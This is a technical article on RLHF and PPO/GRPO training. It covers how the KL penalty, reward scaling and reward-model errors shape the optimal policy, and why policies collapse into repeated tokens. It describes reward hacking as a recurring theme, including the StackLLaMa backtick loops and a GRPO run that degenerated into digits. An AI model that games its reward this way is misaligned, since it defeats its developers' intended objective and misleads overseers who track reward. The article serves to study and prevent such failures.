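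*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse in the sense of responses having a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too. But with a reward gap of 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, all the ordinary responses together have a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is too low for any of them to be sampled in practice.

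A trained network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly, so training can at best find the closest available policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies by their KL divergence from $\pi^*$. The difference between two policies' divergences equals the difference in their KL divergences from the reference model, minus $1/\beta$ times the difference in their average rewards. Only the reward term depends on $\beta$, so as $\beta$ shrinks, any advantage in average reward eventually outweighs any difference in divergence from the reference model. For rewards of 0 or 1, the paper predicts qualitatively that a small $\beta$ drives a network that can't represent $\pi^*$ to concentrate on a few high-reward responses.

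GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, including a low $\beta$, the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. They describe a milder collapse than repeated nonsense. For instance, two correct answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so a rare correct answer stays rare. The same reasoning still applies here, because a better optimiser would reach the degenerate policy more reliably.

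### When the fitted preference is certain

Azar and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people always prefer $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the right probability only if the reward gap is infinite. With an infinite gap, the optimal policy gives $y'$ a probability of zero for any finite $\beta$.

Too few labels can make a divided preference look certain. Azar and colleagues observe that this makes overfitting a substantial risk for language models, because the possible responses vastly outnumber the labelled ones.

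The problem appears in a small experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The experiment had three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, and the comparisons gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on the top response at every KL coefficient tested.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO, optimises the probability that a response is preferred, which can't exceed 1, instead of the log odds, which have no limit. If two responses start out equally likely and people always prefer one of them, IPO's optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, while DPO's gives it 100% at both.

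Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF avoids failing in this way every time because its reward model is underfitted. When the labels are all 0 or 1, the ideal reward gaps are infinite, but in practice the trained model's underfitting keeps them finite. Azar and colleagues consider this crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference model, and DPO loses the benefit because it has no separate reward model.

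At $\beta = 0.2$, if an underfitted reward model assigns a gap of 1.5, the one-in-a-million response receives 0.18% of the optimal policy's probability. If further training of the reward model widens the gap to 5, the response's share exceeds 99.99%.

This protection is accidental, because the reward model's loss doesn't depend on the $\beta$ later chosen for PPO. The argument also covers only responses that labellers compared. Labellers usually haven't seen degenerate responses, so the reward model extrapolates their scores. Longer training probably widens those gaps too, because the scores of all responses depend on the same hidden-state features, but Azar and colleagues don't test this.

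Even finite reward gaps can distort the policy. Near certainty, small differences in probability become large differences in log odds, and therefore in reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compares predicted probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, which differ by 2.3 points of reward. That is enough to multiply the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the policy by about 10 at $\beta = 1$, and by about ten billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

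### Which normalisations change the balance

Most PPO code normalises some quantity during training. This can change the effective strength of the KL penalty, depending on whether it happens before or after the code combines the penalty with the score.

Standardising a score means subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$. The subtraction has no effect on the optimal policy because it shifts every score equally. The division does, because the exponent becomes

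$$\frac{r - \mu}{\sigma\beta}.$$

According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations for RLHF standardise the score before subtracting the KL term. With a KL coefficient of $\beta$, this is equivalent to using a coefficient of $\sigma\beta$ with the original scores, where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If an overconfident reward model triples every reward gap, $\sigma$ triples too, and the optimal policy stays the same.

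Meta used this order for Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 family of open chat models. Its reward models produced scores between 0 and 1, which Meta converted back to log odds and whitened (standardised) before subtracting the penalty. One of its stated reasons was to balance the scores against the KL term. The coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, so one standard deviation of reward could offset 100 or 200 nats of KL. This was a weak penalty even with standardised rewards. At $\beta = 0.01$, a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model would need a reward lead of only 0.14 standard deviations to receive half the probability under the optimal policy. Meta trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so its policies may never have come close to the optimal one.

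The effective KL coefficient also depends on which responses are used to estimate $\sigma$. Some implementations estimate it from the initial policy and keep it constant, as *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes. Others recompute it for every batch, and *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the formula. The purpose there is to reduce gradient variance, but the effective KL coefficient then changes with $\sigma$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and an initial $\sigma$ of 2, the effective coefficient is 0.1. If the policy later narrows to responses with similar scores and $\sigma$ falls to 0.5, the coefficient falls to 0.025. The penalty is then a quarter as strong, when the policy has already lost much of its variety.

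*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that these statistics fluctuate sharply early in training, when the policy is changing fast, which destabilises the updates. Its remedy is to sample many responses from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning begins, compute the statistics once, and freeze them.

A subtler problem is that $\sigma$ also depends on score differences between prompts in a batch. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can give one prompt's responses an average score of 2 and another's an average of 7 without affecting its loss. Such differences increase $\sigma$ even though they don't change the optimal policy for either prompt, which makes the penalty stronger than it would be if $\sigma$ measured only the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt.

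Normalising advantages doesn't change the balance between reward and KL penalty, because PPO has already subtracted the penalty from the reward model's score. One point of reward still offsets the penalty on $1/\beta$ nats of KL divergence. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which doesn't use PPO's value model, also subtracts the weighted KL penalties from the reward before standardising the advantages across a large batch.

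Huang and colleagues document another option in the original summarisation code, which is to whiten the rewards of individual tokens. Those rewards already include the KL penalties, so whitening them also leaves the penalty's weight relative to the reward model's score unchanged. However, the code adds the mean back after dividing by the standard deviation, which gives every token the same extra amount and could favour longer or shorter responses.

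Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, samples several responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

A Hugging Face course gives an example with a group of eight responses, four correct and four wrong. Correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.53. This gives each correct response an advantage of 0.94 and each wrong one −0.94.

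In standard GRPO the KL term is a separate part of the loss, so dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales only the reward and does change its balance with the penalty. Tripling all the scores leaves the advantages unchanged, so an error in the reward model's overall scale has no effect. But the division also magnifies trivial differences. If four responses score 2.00 and four score 2.02, the advantages are again −0.94 and 0.94. When scores are this close, noise in the reward model has as much weight relative to the penalty as the difference between right and wrong answers.

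The formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't describe standard GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO's objective would be close to that of RLHF if it dropped the division by the standard deviation and reversed the direction of its KL penalty, which effectively measures the divergence from the reference model to the policy.

None of these methods corrects an error confined to one rare response. Suppose the scores of ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model wrongly scores one odd string 5 points above them. The string almost never appears in the samples used to compute $\sigma$, so standardisation leaves it 5 points ahead. Normalisation doesn't seem to replace the penalty in practice either. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tried various ways of rescaling and clipping rewards, and found that only a penalty on entropy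 or KL divergence kept training stable for long.

### Errors on rare responses

A reward model can have the right scale and still be badly wrong about text that its training data rarely contain. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this situation. (This is a different group from the one that documented the summarisation project.)

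The analysis assumes that the compared responses come from the reference model, so the learned reward is accurate on average for responses that model tends to produce. But an error of 5 points on a response with a one-in-a-million probability adds only 0.000025 to the mean squared error, so even a large held-out set would be unlikely to reveal it.

A policy that moves onto that response makes it a million times likelier. KL divergence counts the logarithm of this ratio, 13.8. Huang, Zhan and colleagues recommend adding the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

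$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

For complete collapse onto the same response, this comes to about 500,000.

There is a statistical reason for choosing this measure. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward gaps when both responses come from the reference model. If one of the responses comes from a new policy instead, Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that the average error is at most about

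$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1 + D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

up to a constant factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the bound is 0.14, and the reward model remains informative. For the collapsed policy it is about 71 points, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the chi-squared divergence small therefore keeps the policy where the reward model's measured accuracy still means something.

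If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. Adding the chi-squared term lowers this limit to about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 2, the optimal policy gives the degenerate response 99.8% of its probability under the KL penalty alone, compared with about 0.002% under the combined penalty.

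Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a small case with four responses in which the data can't identify the true reward. The number of comparisons, $n$, also sets how rare two of the responses are. With $n = 10$, the reference model produces a safe response worth 0.5 half the time, a worthless filler 40% of the time, and two rare responses 5% of the time each. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but there is about a 12% chance that neither appears in any of the ten comparisons. The fitted reward model may then swap their rewards.

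If it does, the KL-regularised policy at $\beta = 0.1$ puts 94% of its probability on the worthless rare response, and its true average reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. With the combined penalty at the same $\beta$, the policy puts 72% on the safe response and 26% on the worthless rare one, for a true average reward of 0.36. A larger $\beta$ would also protect the KL-regularised policy, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove, with a more elaborate construction, that sometimes no value of $\beta$ gives a good compromise.

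These results are about learning from a fixed set of comparisons. The argument still applies to PPO if the reward model stays frozen, because PPO generates new responses but no new human judgements correct the reward model. The theoretical guarantees for KL regularisation are stronger when feedback keeps arriving. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the total shortfall from the optimum then grows only logarithmically.

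### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where a few responses have enormous errors in their scores. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper models the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and the outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

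If the rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average.

If the reference policy's rewards exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, a policy that gives responses with rewards above 1,000 a total probability of 1% raises the expected reward by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Giving responses with rewards above a million a total probability of 0.001% raises it by at least as much, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence needed for the same gain stays near 10 nats however large $t$ becomes.

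In the heavy-tailed case, $Z(x)$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no optimal policy exists, and raising $\beta$ doesn't change that. If the heavy tail comes from error while true quality is light-tailed, a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward and be no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. They give the last result more weight because a language model is a more realistic starting policy than random tokens.

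A direct search for token sequences that Starling scores highly found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses, but its log-probability under the chat model was −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by only about 0.02. By the crossover rule, it would dominate the optimal policy only at a $\beta$ below about 0.0014. So a high-scoring string can cause collapse only if it is also reasonably likely under the reference model.

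This is reassuring about those two reward models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Light-tailed error is also not enough by itself to guarantee high true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality can grow without limit as $\beta$ falls if quality has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. They think independence fails in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right but makes large errors on middling ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but selecting for extremely high reward still picks out middling responses.

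They suggest that this dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true quality fall during optimisation, even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Separating scale errors from ranking errors

Rescaling the reward and changing $\beta$ both alter the ratio of the reward scale to $\beta$. As that ratio grows, the optimal policy moves along a fixed path from the reference model towards the highest-scoring response. If the reward model's only error were an inflated scale, dividing its rewards by the right constant, or multiplying $\beta$ by it, would give the same optimal policy as a calibrated reward model.

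Errors in the reward model's ranking persist all along the path. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.01 to a good response and $10^{-6}$ to a degenerate one, with ordinary responses making up the rest. The reward model scores the good response 1 point above the ordinary ones and the degenerate response 3 points above them.

| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
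| 0.5 | 93.0% | 6.9% | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 76.6% | 21.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.23 | 44.5% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 25.8% | 56.9% |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The good response never gets more than about 35% of the policy's probability, and at that peak the degenerate response already has about a fifth. Dividing all the rewards by three gives the same rows, with each $\beta$ a third as large. If the reward model scored the degenerate response no higher than the ordinary ones, the good response would have 99.5% at $\beta = 0.1$.

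One can test this by estimating the divisor on held-out comparisons, rescaling the rewards and training again with the same $\beta$. If the policy now improves on the reference model and keeps improving as $\beta$ falls towards its usual range, the reward scale was the problem. If the policy only moves back towards the reference model, and produces nonsense again as soon as $\beta$ falls, the reward model is ranking the nonsense too high.

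## How the policy collapses into repeated tokens

The formula for the optimal policy shows where training is heading, but not how PPO gets there. PPO learns only from responses the policy has sampled, so a degenerate string can't dominate the policy's outputs until the policy produces it, or something like it, by chance.

### The feedback loop

Suppose one summary in a batch of 512 contains a word that the reward model overrates. That summary scores 6, while the others average 2. The value model predicted about 2, so the summary scores about 4 points higher than predicted, and its tokens receive positive advantages.

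PPO raises the probability of some tokens more than others. The score arrives at the last token, and with a discount of 0.95 per token, the first of 53 tokens would be credited with only 7% of a prediction error at the end. But the value model in the summarisation project started from the reward model's weights, so its prediction may jump as soon as the overrated word appears. If it does, the prediction error occurs at that word, and PPO raises that word's probability in particular.

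The next batch is likely to contain more such responses, and the cycle repeats. In the table below, each response is treated as a unit. Favoured responses are assumed to score 4 points above ordinary ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. PPO then rescales the advantages across the batch as usual.

| Favoured share of the batch | Advantage of a favoured response | Advantage of an ordinary response | Ordinary responses out of 512 |
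|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.68 | −0.04 | 507 |
| 10% | 2.30 | −0.26 | 461 |
| 50% | 0.89 | −0.89 | 256 |
| 90% | 0.26 | −2.30 | 51 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.68 | 5 |

Early in training, PPO mostly raises the probability of high-reward responses. Near the end, it mostly lowers the probability of ordinary ones, and the few sensible summaries left in the batch get the most negative advantages.

When the favoured string makes up 99.9% of responses, about 60% of batches contain no ordinary response for PPO to compare it with. The KL penalty can't reverse the collapse at this point, because PPO counts it as part of the reward. Every response in the batch carries roughly the same penalty, which the value model has learned to predict, so no token gets an advantage for being closer to the reference model.

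Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, prove a version of this loop for a related method. They study GRPO on problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. Their proof has three steps:

- The most common answer in a group gets a positive push, whether or not it is correct.
- Part of that push goes into a bias term that the network uses for every prompt, so the answer becomes likelier on all problems.
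- Once every sample gives the same answer, all advantages are zero and learning stops. Before that point, the occasional different answer gets a negative advantage, which makes it rarer still.

Experiments with existing methods of this kind showed the same pattern. Accuracy often improved at first, then dropped sharply as the number of distinct answers fell, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches.

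Shared parameters help explain why a collapsed policy ignores its prompt, including in PPO. The feedback loop is stronger under majority voting because an answer earns more reward as it becomes more common, whereas a frozen reward model gives a string the same score however often it appears.

Chance matters in both cases, since a flaw in the reward does no harm until the policy happens to sample an output that exploits it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly attributes reward hacking to training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards.

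### Why clipping doesn't reverse the loop

Clipping only slows the loop, because its 20% limit is measured from the current policy at each batch. At 20% growth per batch, a favoured response goes from 1% of the batch to 50% in about 22 batches.

The limit also applies to each token separately, while the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If five tokens each become 20% more likely, the response becomes about 2.5 times as likely.

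Clipping never pulls a token back towards its original probability, and it can slow a recovery. If an ordinary token has fallen to a probability of 0.001 and then appears in a response that scores well, raising its probability above 0.0012 on that batch does not improve PPO's clipped objective.

In the experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, changing the clipping range had little effect on the results, and clipping did not stabilise training the way the KL penalty did.

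### Why repetition is cheap in KL

The KL penalty depends on the probability the reference model assigns to the policy's text. Once a word starts repeating, language models assign high probability to further repetitions, so the penalty for repeating a word a hundred times is smaller than one might expect.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) examines why GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gets stuck in loops. Each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, whatever their length, and even for phrases sampled at random.

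Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect more systematically. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, then gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. After a single repeat, the model assigned more than 90% of the tokens a higher probability than it had the first time, even in the random sentences. The average probability kept rising with further repeats, then levelled off. Sentences that started with a higher probability rose faster and levelled off at a higher value.

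Only about 0.02% of the sentences in the model's training text repeat the one before, so the model can't simply have copied this repetition from people. Xu and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut of looking for the same words earlier in the text and copying whatever followed them. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) puts more weight on the training data. It reports a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output. Selectively dropping the model's attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced the repetition in its output.

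These results apply directly to PPO. Xu and colleagues wrote the repeated text themselves and measured the probabilities the model assigned to it. PPO code takes the same measurement when it scores the policy's text under the reference model. Their model was small by current standards, so the exact numbers won't apply to current models, but the effect still appears in recent work. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which covers small models for extracting text from documents, describes the same feedback for single tokens, where producing a token makes it more likely to come next.

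To see what this does to the penalty, take an invented example of one token written 100 times. The reference model gives the first copy a probability of 0.001, the second 0.05, the third 0.3, and each of the other 97 copies 0.95. If the policy writes this string with near certainty, its KL divergence is

$$-\ln 0.001 - \ln 0.05 - \ln 0.3 - 97\ln 0.95 \approx 6.9 + 3.0 + 1.2 + 5.0 = 16.1 \text{ nats}.$$

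A string of 100 unrelated tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, would add about 460 nats to the KL term. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty subtracts 0.8 points of reward for the repeated token and 23 for the unrelated tokens.

Repeating one token produces an even smaller KL divergence from the reference model than giving one fixed, fluent response. If the reference model gives each token of that response a probability of 0.5, always producing it results in a divergence of 69 nats. With a 2-point lead in reward, the repeated token would dominate the optimal policy at any $\beta$ below about 0.12, compared with 0.004 for the unrelated tokens.

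Most of the KL divergence from the reference model comes from starting the loop. The first three copies account for 11.1 of the 16.1 nats for 100 copies, and going from 100 copies to 200 adds only 5.1. If the reward model also favours long responses, the policy can lengthen a response by repeating a token, with little added divergence. Ending the loop may add more. Where the code penalises responses that never reach an end token, the policy has to produce one in the middle of a loop, and if the reference model gave that token a probability of 0.001 there, the total would rise by 6.9 nats.

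The same tendency makes repetition easy to discover, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. With the probabilities above, the starting policy writes the token twice in a row about once every 20,000 positions. A run of a million 53-token summaries would produce roughly 2,600 such pairs even if the policy never changed. By contrast, the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found by direct search was so unlikely that no policy would find it by sampling.

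Ye and colleagues add a lemma about where in a response the policy is likely to change. GRPO's penalty on each token is

$$\phi(r) = r - \ln r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi},$$

which is zero when the two models agree on the token and positive otherwise. Suppose the policy doubles the probability of every token it changes, so each one costs 0.19. Changing 300 tokens of reasoning costs 58, but changing a three-token answer costs 0.6. Since majority voting rewards only the answer, training favours changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone.

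The proof compares penalties for departing from the reference model, but doesn't establish how far each token has to move to get the reward. It also assumes that the reward depends only on a short span, whereas a reward model scores the whole response. Still, a repeated-token loop has a similar structure, because most of the departure from the reference model happens in the first few tokens, even if the output is 100 tokens long.

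### Which tokens reward models favour

The reward model determines which token is worth repeating. To find the tokens that reward models favour, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open models with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a complete answer, including word fragments, pieces of code, emoji and blank space. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine of them ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench.

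For the 2-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring answer was "LOVE" in capitals, at 4.56. "Felicity" scored 4.47 and "love" in lower case 4.34, with "wonder", "HOPE" and "JOY" slightly lower. Slurs and words for violent crimes scored lowest, at around −9.5.

These are sensible preferences, but small differences in reward matter under a weak KL penalty. Capital letters alone add 0.22 points here. At $\beta = 0.05$, that lead multiplies the odds of "LOVE" over "love" by nearly 80 in the optimal policy. People probably don't prefer the capitals nearly that strongly.

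The rankings differed considerably between reward models, even those from the same developer. A string that a policy collapses into under one reward model may therefore score poorly under another. The models were more sensitive to differences among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones. They also gave low scores to references to some identity groups, such as "Jews" and "Black people", which Christian and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of training for harmlessness.

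Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens, which is their most relevant finding for collapse. Frequent tokens also tend to be likelier under the reference model, so they incur a smaller KL penalty. Both effects would push the policy towards the same common tokens, though Christian and colleagues didn't train a policy to test this.

The single-token search can't show that reward models score repetition highly, because it scored each token only once, as the answer to a question that asked for one word. A further search over sequences of several tokens found similar biases. An engineer could adapt the method by scoring each token repeated 50 times as the response to a few ordinary prompts, which takes one pass of the reward model per token and prompt. The policy might collapse into any string that scores higher than real responses.

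### Recorded cases

The clearest published case of repeated tokens comes from *StackLLaMa*, a Hugging Face project by Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023). They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer questions from Stack Exchange, with users' votes on answers as the preferences. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* describes how they trained the reward model in one pass through 100,000 pairs of answers, then used PPO to train the policy against it.

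*StackLlama*, the team's guide to the project, reports that the reward sometimes jumped suddenly. The samples from those runs were mostly repeated triple backticks, the marker that opens a block of code. Answers containing code usually ranked higher on the sites, and the reward model had learned this pattern. The team saw the problem fairly rarely and expected the KL penalty to counteract it in general.

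The reward model went through its data only once, so repeated passes can't explain the failure. In real answers, the marker comes with useful code, and the reward model learned that correlation. The policy then produced text that had the marker without the code. This is a ranking error, so rescaling the rewards wouldn't correct it. The marker is presumably also common in the Stack Exchange answers used to fine-tune the starting model, so the first copy would have added little to the KL divergence.

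*Secrets of RLHF* reports a collapse that was measured more closely. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with plain PPO, mainly on Chinese data, and compared its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. Reward climbed and the training loss converged smoothly, but judgements by people and GPT-4 did not improve to match. The policy had settled into what the paper calls fixed generative patterns. The paper doesn't describe these as single repeated tokens, so this collapse may have been milder than the one with backticks.

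As the policy collapsed, its responses became longer, KL divergence rose, and perplexity fell, which means that the policy assigned higher probability to the tokens it wrote. The researchers also scored responses to held-out prompts at different stages of training. The distribution of scores stayed much the same while training was stable, then developed a long tail of extreme values after the collapse. The researchers concluded that the best version of the policy comes from before the collapse. Some runs with clipped rewards looked stable, but their metrics kept drifting in the same direction, and the researchers expected these runs to collapse too with longer training.

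*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a run that ended in nonsense for a different reason. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was supposed to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. A hand-written rule set the reward to the negative of the difference between the response's length and 20, so there was no reward model to overfit or exploit. Before the run had covered 1% of the data, the model was answering every prompt with random numbers up to its 256-token limit.

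The repeated tokens earned a low reward. Longer responses scored worse, with −80 for 100 characters and −236 for 256. But all eight responses to a prompt had the same length and so the same reward, which made every advantage zero. The policy could no longer learn that shorter responses were better. The post doesn't establish why the responses grew longer.

The KL divergence in this run rose during the collapse and then fell to about 0.05, while the output remained nonsense. If the logged value is an average per token, that is about 13 nats over 256 tokens. GRPO's separate KL term still affected the updates after the advantages vanished. The reference model probably predicts more digits after a long run of digits, just as it predicts that a repeated word will continue.

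### Diagnosing a collapse

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends watching the average reward and the KL divergence first, and ideally keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10. It also advises reading the generated text, since some faults are obvious there but hard to see in the metrics.

Reward alone is a poor guide to collapse because it rises in both good and bad runs. A sudden jump is more suspicious than a steady climb, but the average reward can hide the early stages of collapse. In the earlier example, when the five favoured responses make up 1% of the batch, they raise the average by only 0.04 points. Sorting the batch by score would put them at or near the top, so it makes sense to read the highest-scoring samples first.

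The spread of rewards can also be a warning sign. In the same example, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2.2 when half the responses are favoured, then falls to about 1.1 when 99% are. It would fall further if the favoured responses became identical. A narrow spread late in training can therefore mean that the policy has stopped producing anything but favoured responses.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model, but a policy can collapse into repetition while its KL divergence stays low. A policy that writes the 100-token loop half the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL divergence of only about 7.4 nats, which is within Hugging Face's recommended range.

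Entropy and perplexity measure certainty more directly. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If one token has 99% of the probability and another has the rest, the entropy is 0.06 nats, compared with 2.3 for an even choice among ten tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a value of 1 means complete certainty. The reference model's perplexity on the 100-token loop is about 1.2, compared with 2 for the fixed fluent response and 100 for the unrelated tokens. The loop scores better than the fluent response, so a sharp fall in perplexity should cause concern.

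A direct test for repetition is to count n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{repetition}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

A response that writes one token 100 times has 97 four-token sequences but only one distinct one, so its repetition score is 99%. Xu and colleagues report that human text scores 1.1% on their own measure of four-word repetition. Code and tables repeat more than prose, so the right baseline depends on the task. Comparing the policy with the reference model on the same prompts accounts for these differences between tasks.

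Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists further signs of unstable optimisation. The value model's loss may spike, and an automatically adjusted KL coefficient often rises before numerical problems appear. These signs aren't specific to repetition.

The table gives typical patterns for collapse and for three other problems that can resemble it.

| Problem | Reward | KL estimate | Repetition within a response | Variety across responses |
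|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | Often jumps | Rises, sometimes modestly | Very high | Very low |
| Wordiness | Rises gradually | Rises | Near normal | Near normal |
| Lost diversity in fluent text | Rises or levels off | Rises | Near normal | Low |
| Unsuitable sampling settings | Total rises without a better score | Negative | Varies | Varies |

Response length alone doesn't show whether a policy has become wordy or has collapsed. *Secrets of RLHF* reports that length followed a similar course early in training under every method tested, including those that stayed stable, and suggests that the reward model may have been biased. A wordy policy still answers the prompt and adds new sentences, while a looping policy adds more copies of the same text.

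Lost diversity is harder to detect because each response may read well. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the useful measurement was the number of distinct final answers in a batch, since an ordinary repetition score would miss a drop in that number. For open-ended tasks, one can compare several responses to the same prompt, then compare responses across unrelated prompts. If responses to the same prompt are alike but responses to different prompts still differ, the policy has lost variety but still responds to its input.

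Negative KL estimates come from how the responses are sampled. True KL divergence can't be negative, but PPO code estimates it from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, and the estimate is only valid if those tokens are sampled from the policy's own distribution. Hugging Face warns that some generation settings break this condition. For example, a minimum length forbids the end token until the response is long enough, and top-k sampling picks only from the $k$ most likely tokens.

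When responses have a minimum length, the policy can shift probability onto the end token while the sampler is still barred from picking it. Suppose the policy gives the end token 0.98 and some ordinary word 0.01, while the reference model gives that word 0.4. If the sampler picks the word, the log ratio is $\ln(0.01/0.4)$, or −3.7. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty then adds 0.18 points to the reward instead of subtracting from it, and 30 such tokens add 5.5 points. PPO reinforces this bonus like any other reward, and collecting it can be much easier to learn than writing better responses.

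One can recognise this fault by logging the reward model's score separately from the KL term. Hugging Face recommends sampling from the policy's full distribution, with no minimum length and no top-k or similar cut-off, and reports that these settings usually avoid the problem.

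## Stopping reward-model training early

A reward model's reward gaps tend to widen the longer it trains on the same comparisons. Early stopping uses held-out comparisons to choose a point to end training before the training loss reaches its minimum. It takes little extra effort and happens before any reinforcement learning. It doesn't prevent every collapse, though, since the reward model used to train the policy that produced repeated backticks had gone through its data only once.

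### The procedure

Engineers first set aside some comparisons for validation, splitting the data so that no prompt appears in both the training and validation sets. If labellers compared several responses to one prompt, a random split could put the same response in both sets, and a model that had memorised that response's score would appear accurate on the held-out pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) split the data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models by user, so the validation and test sets contained no data from users in the training set (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

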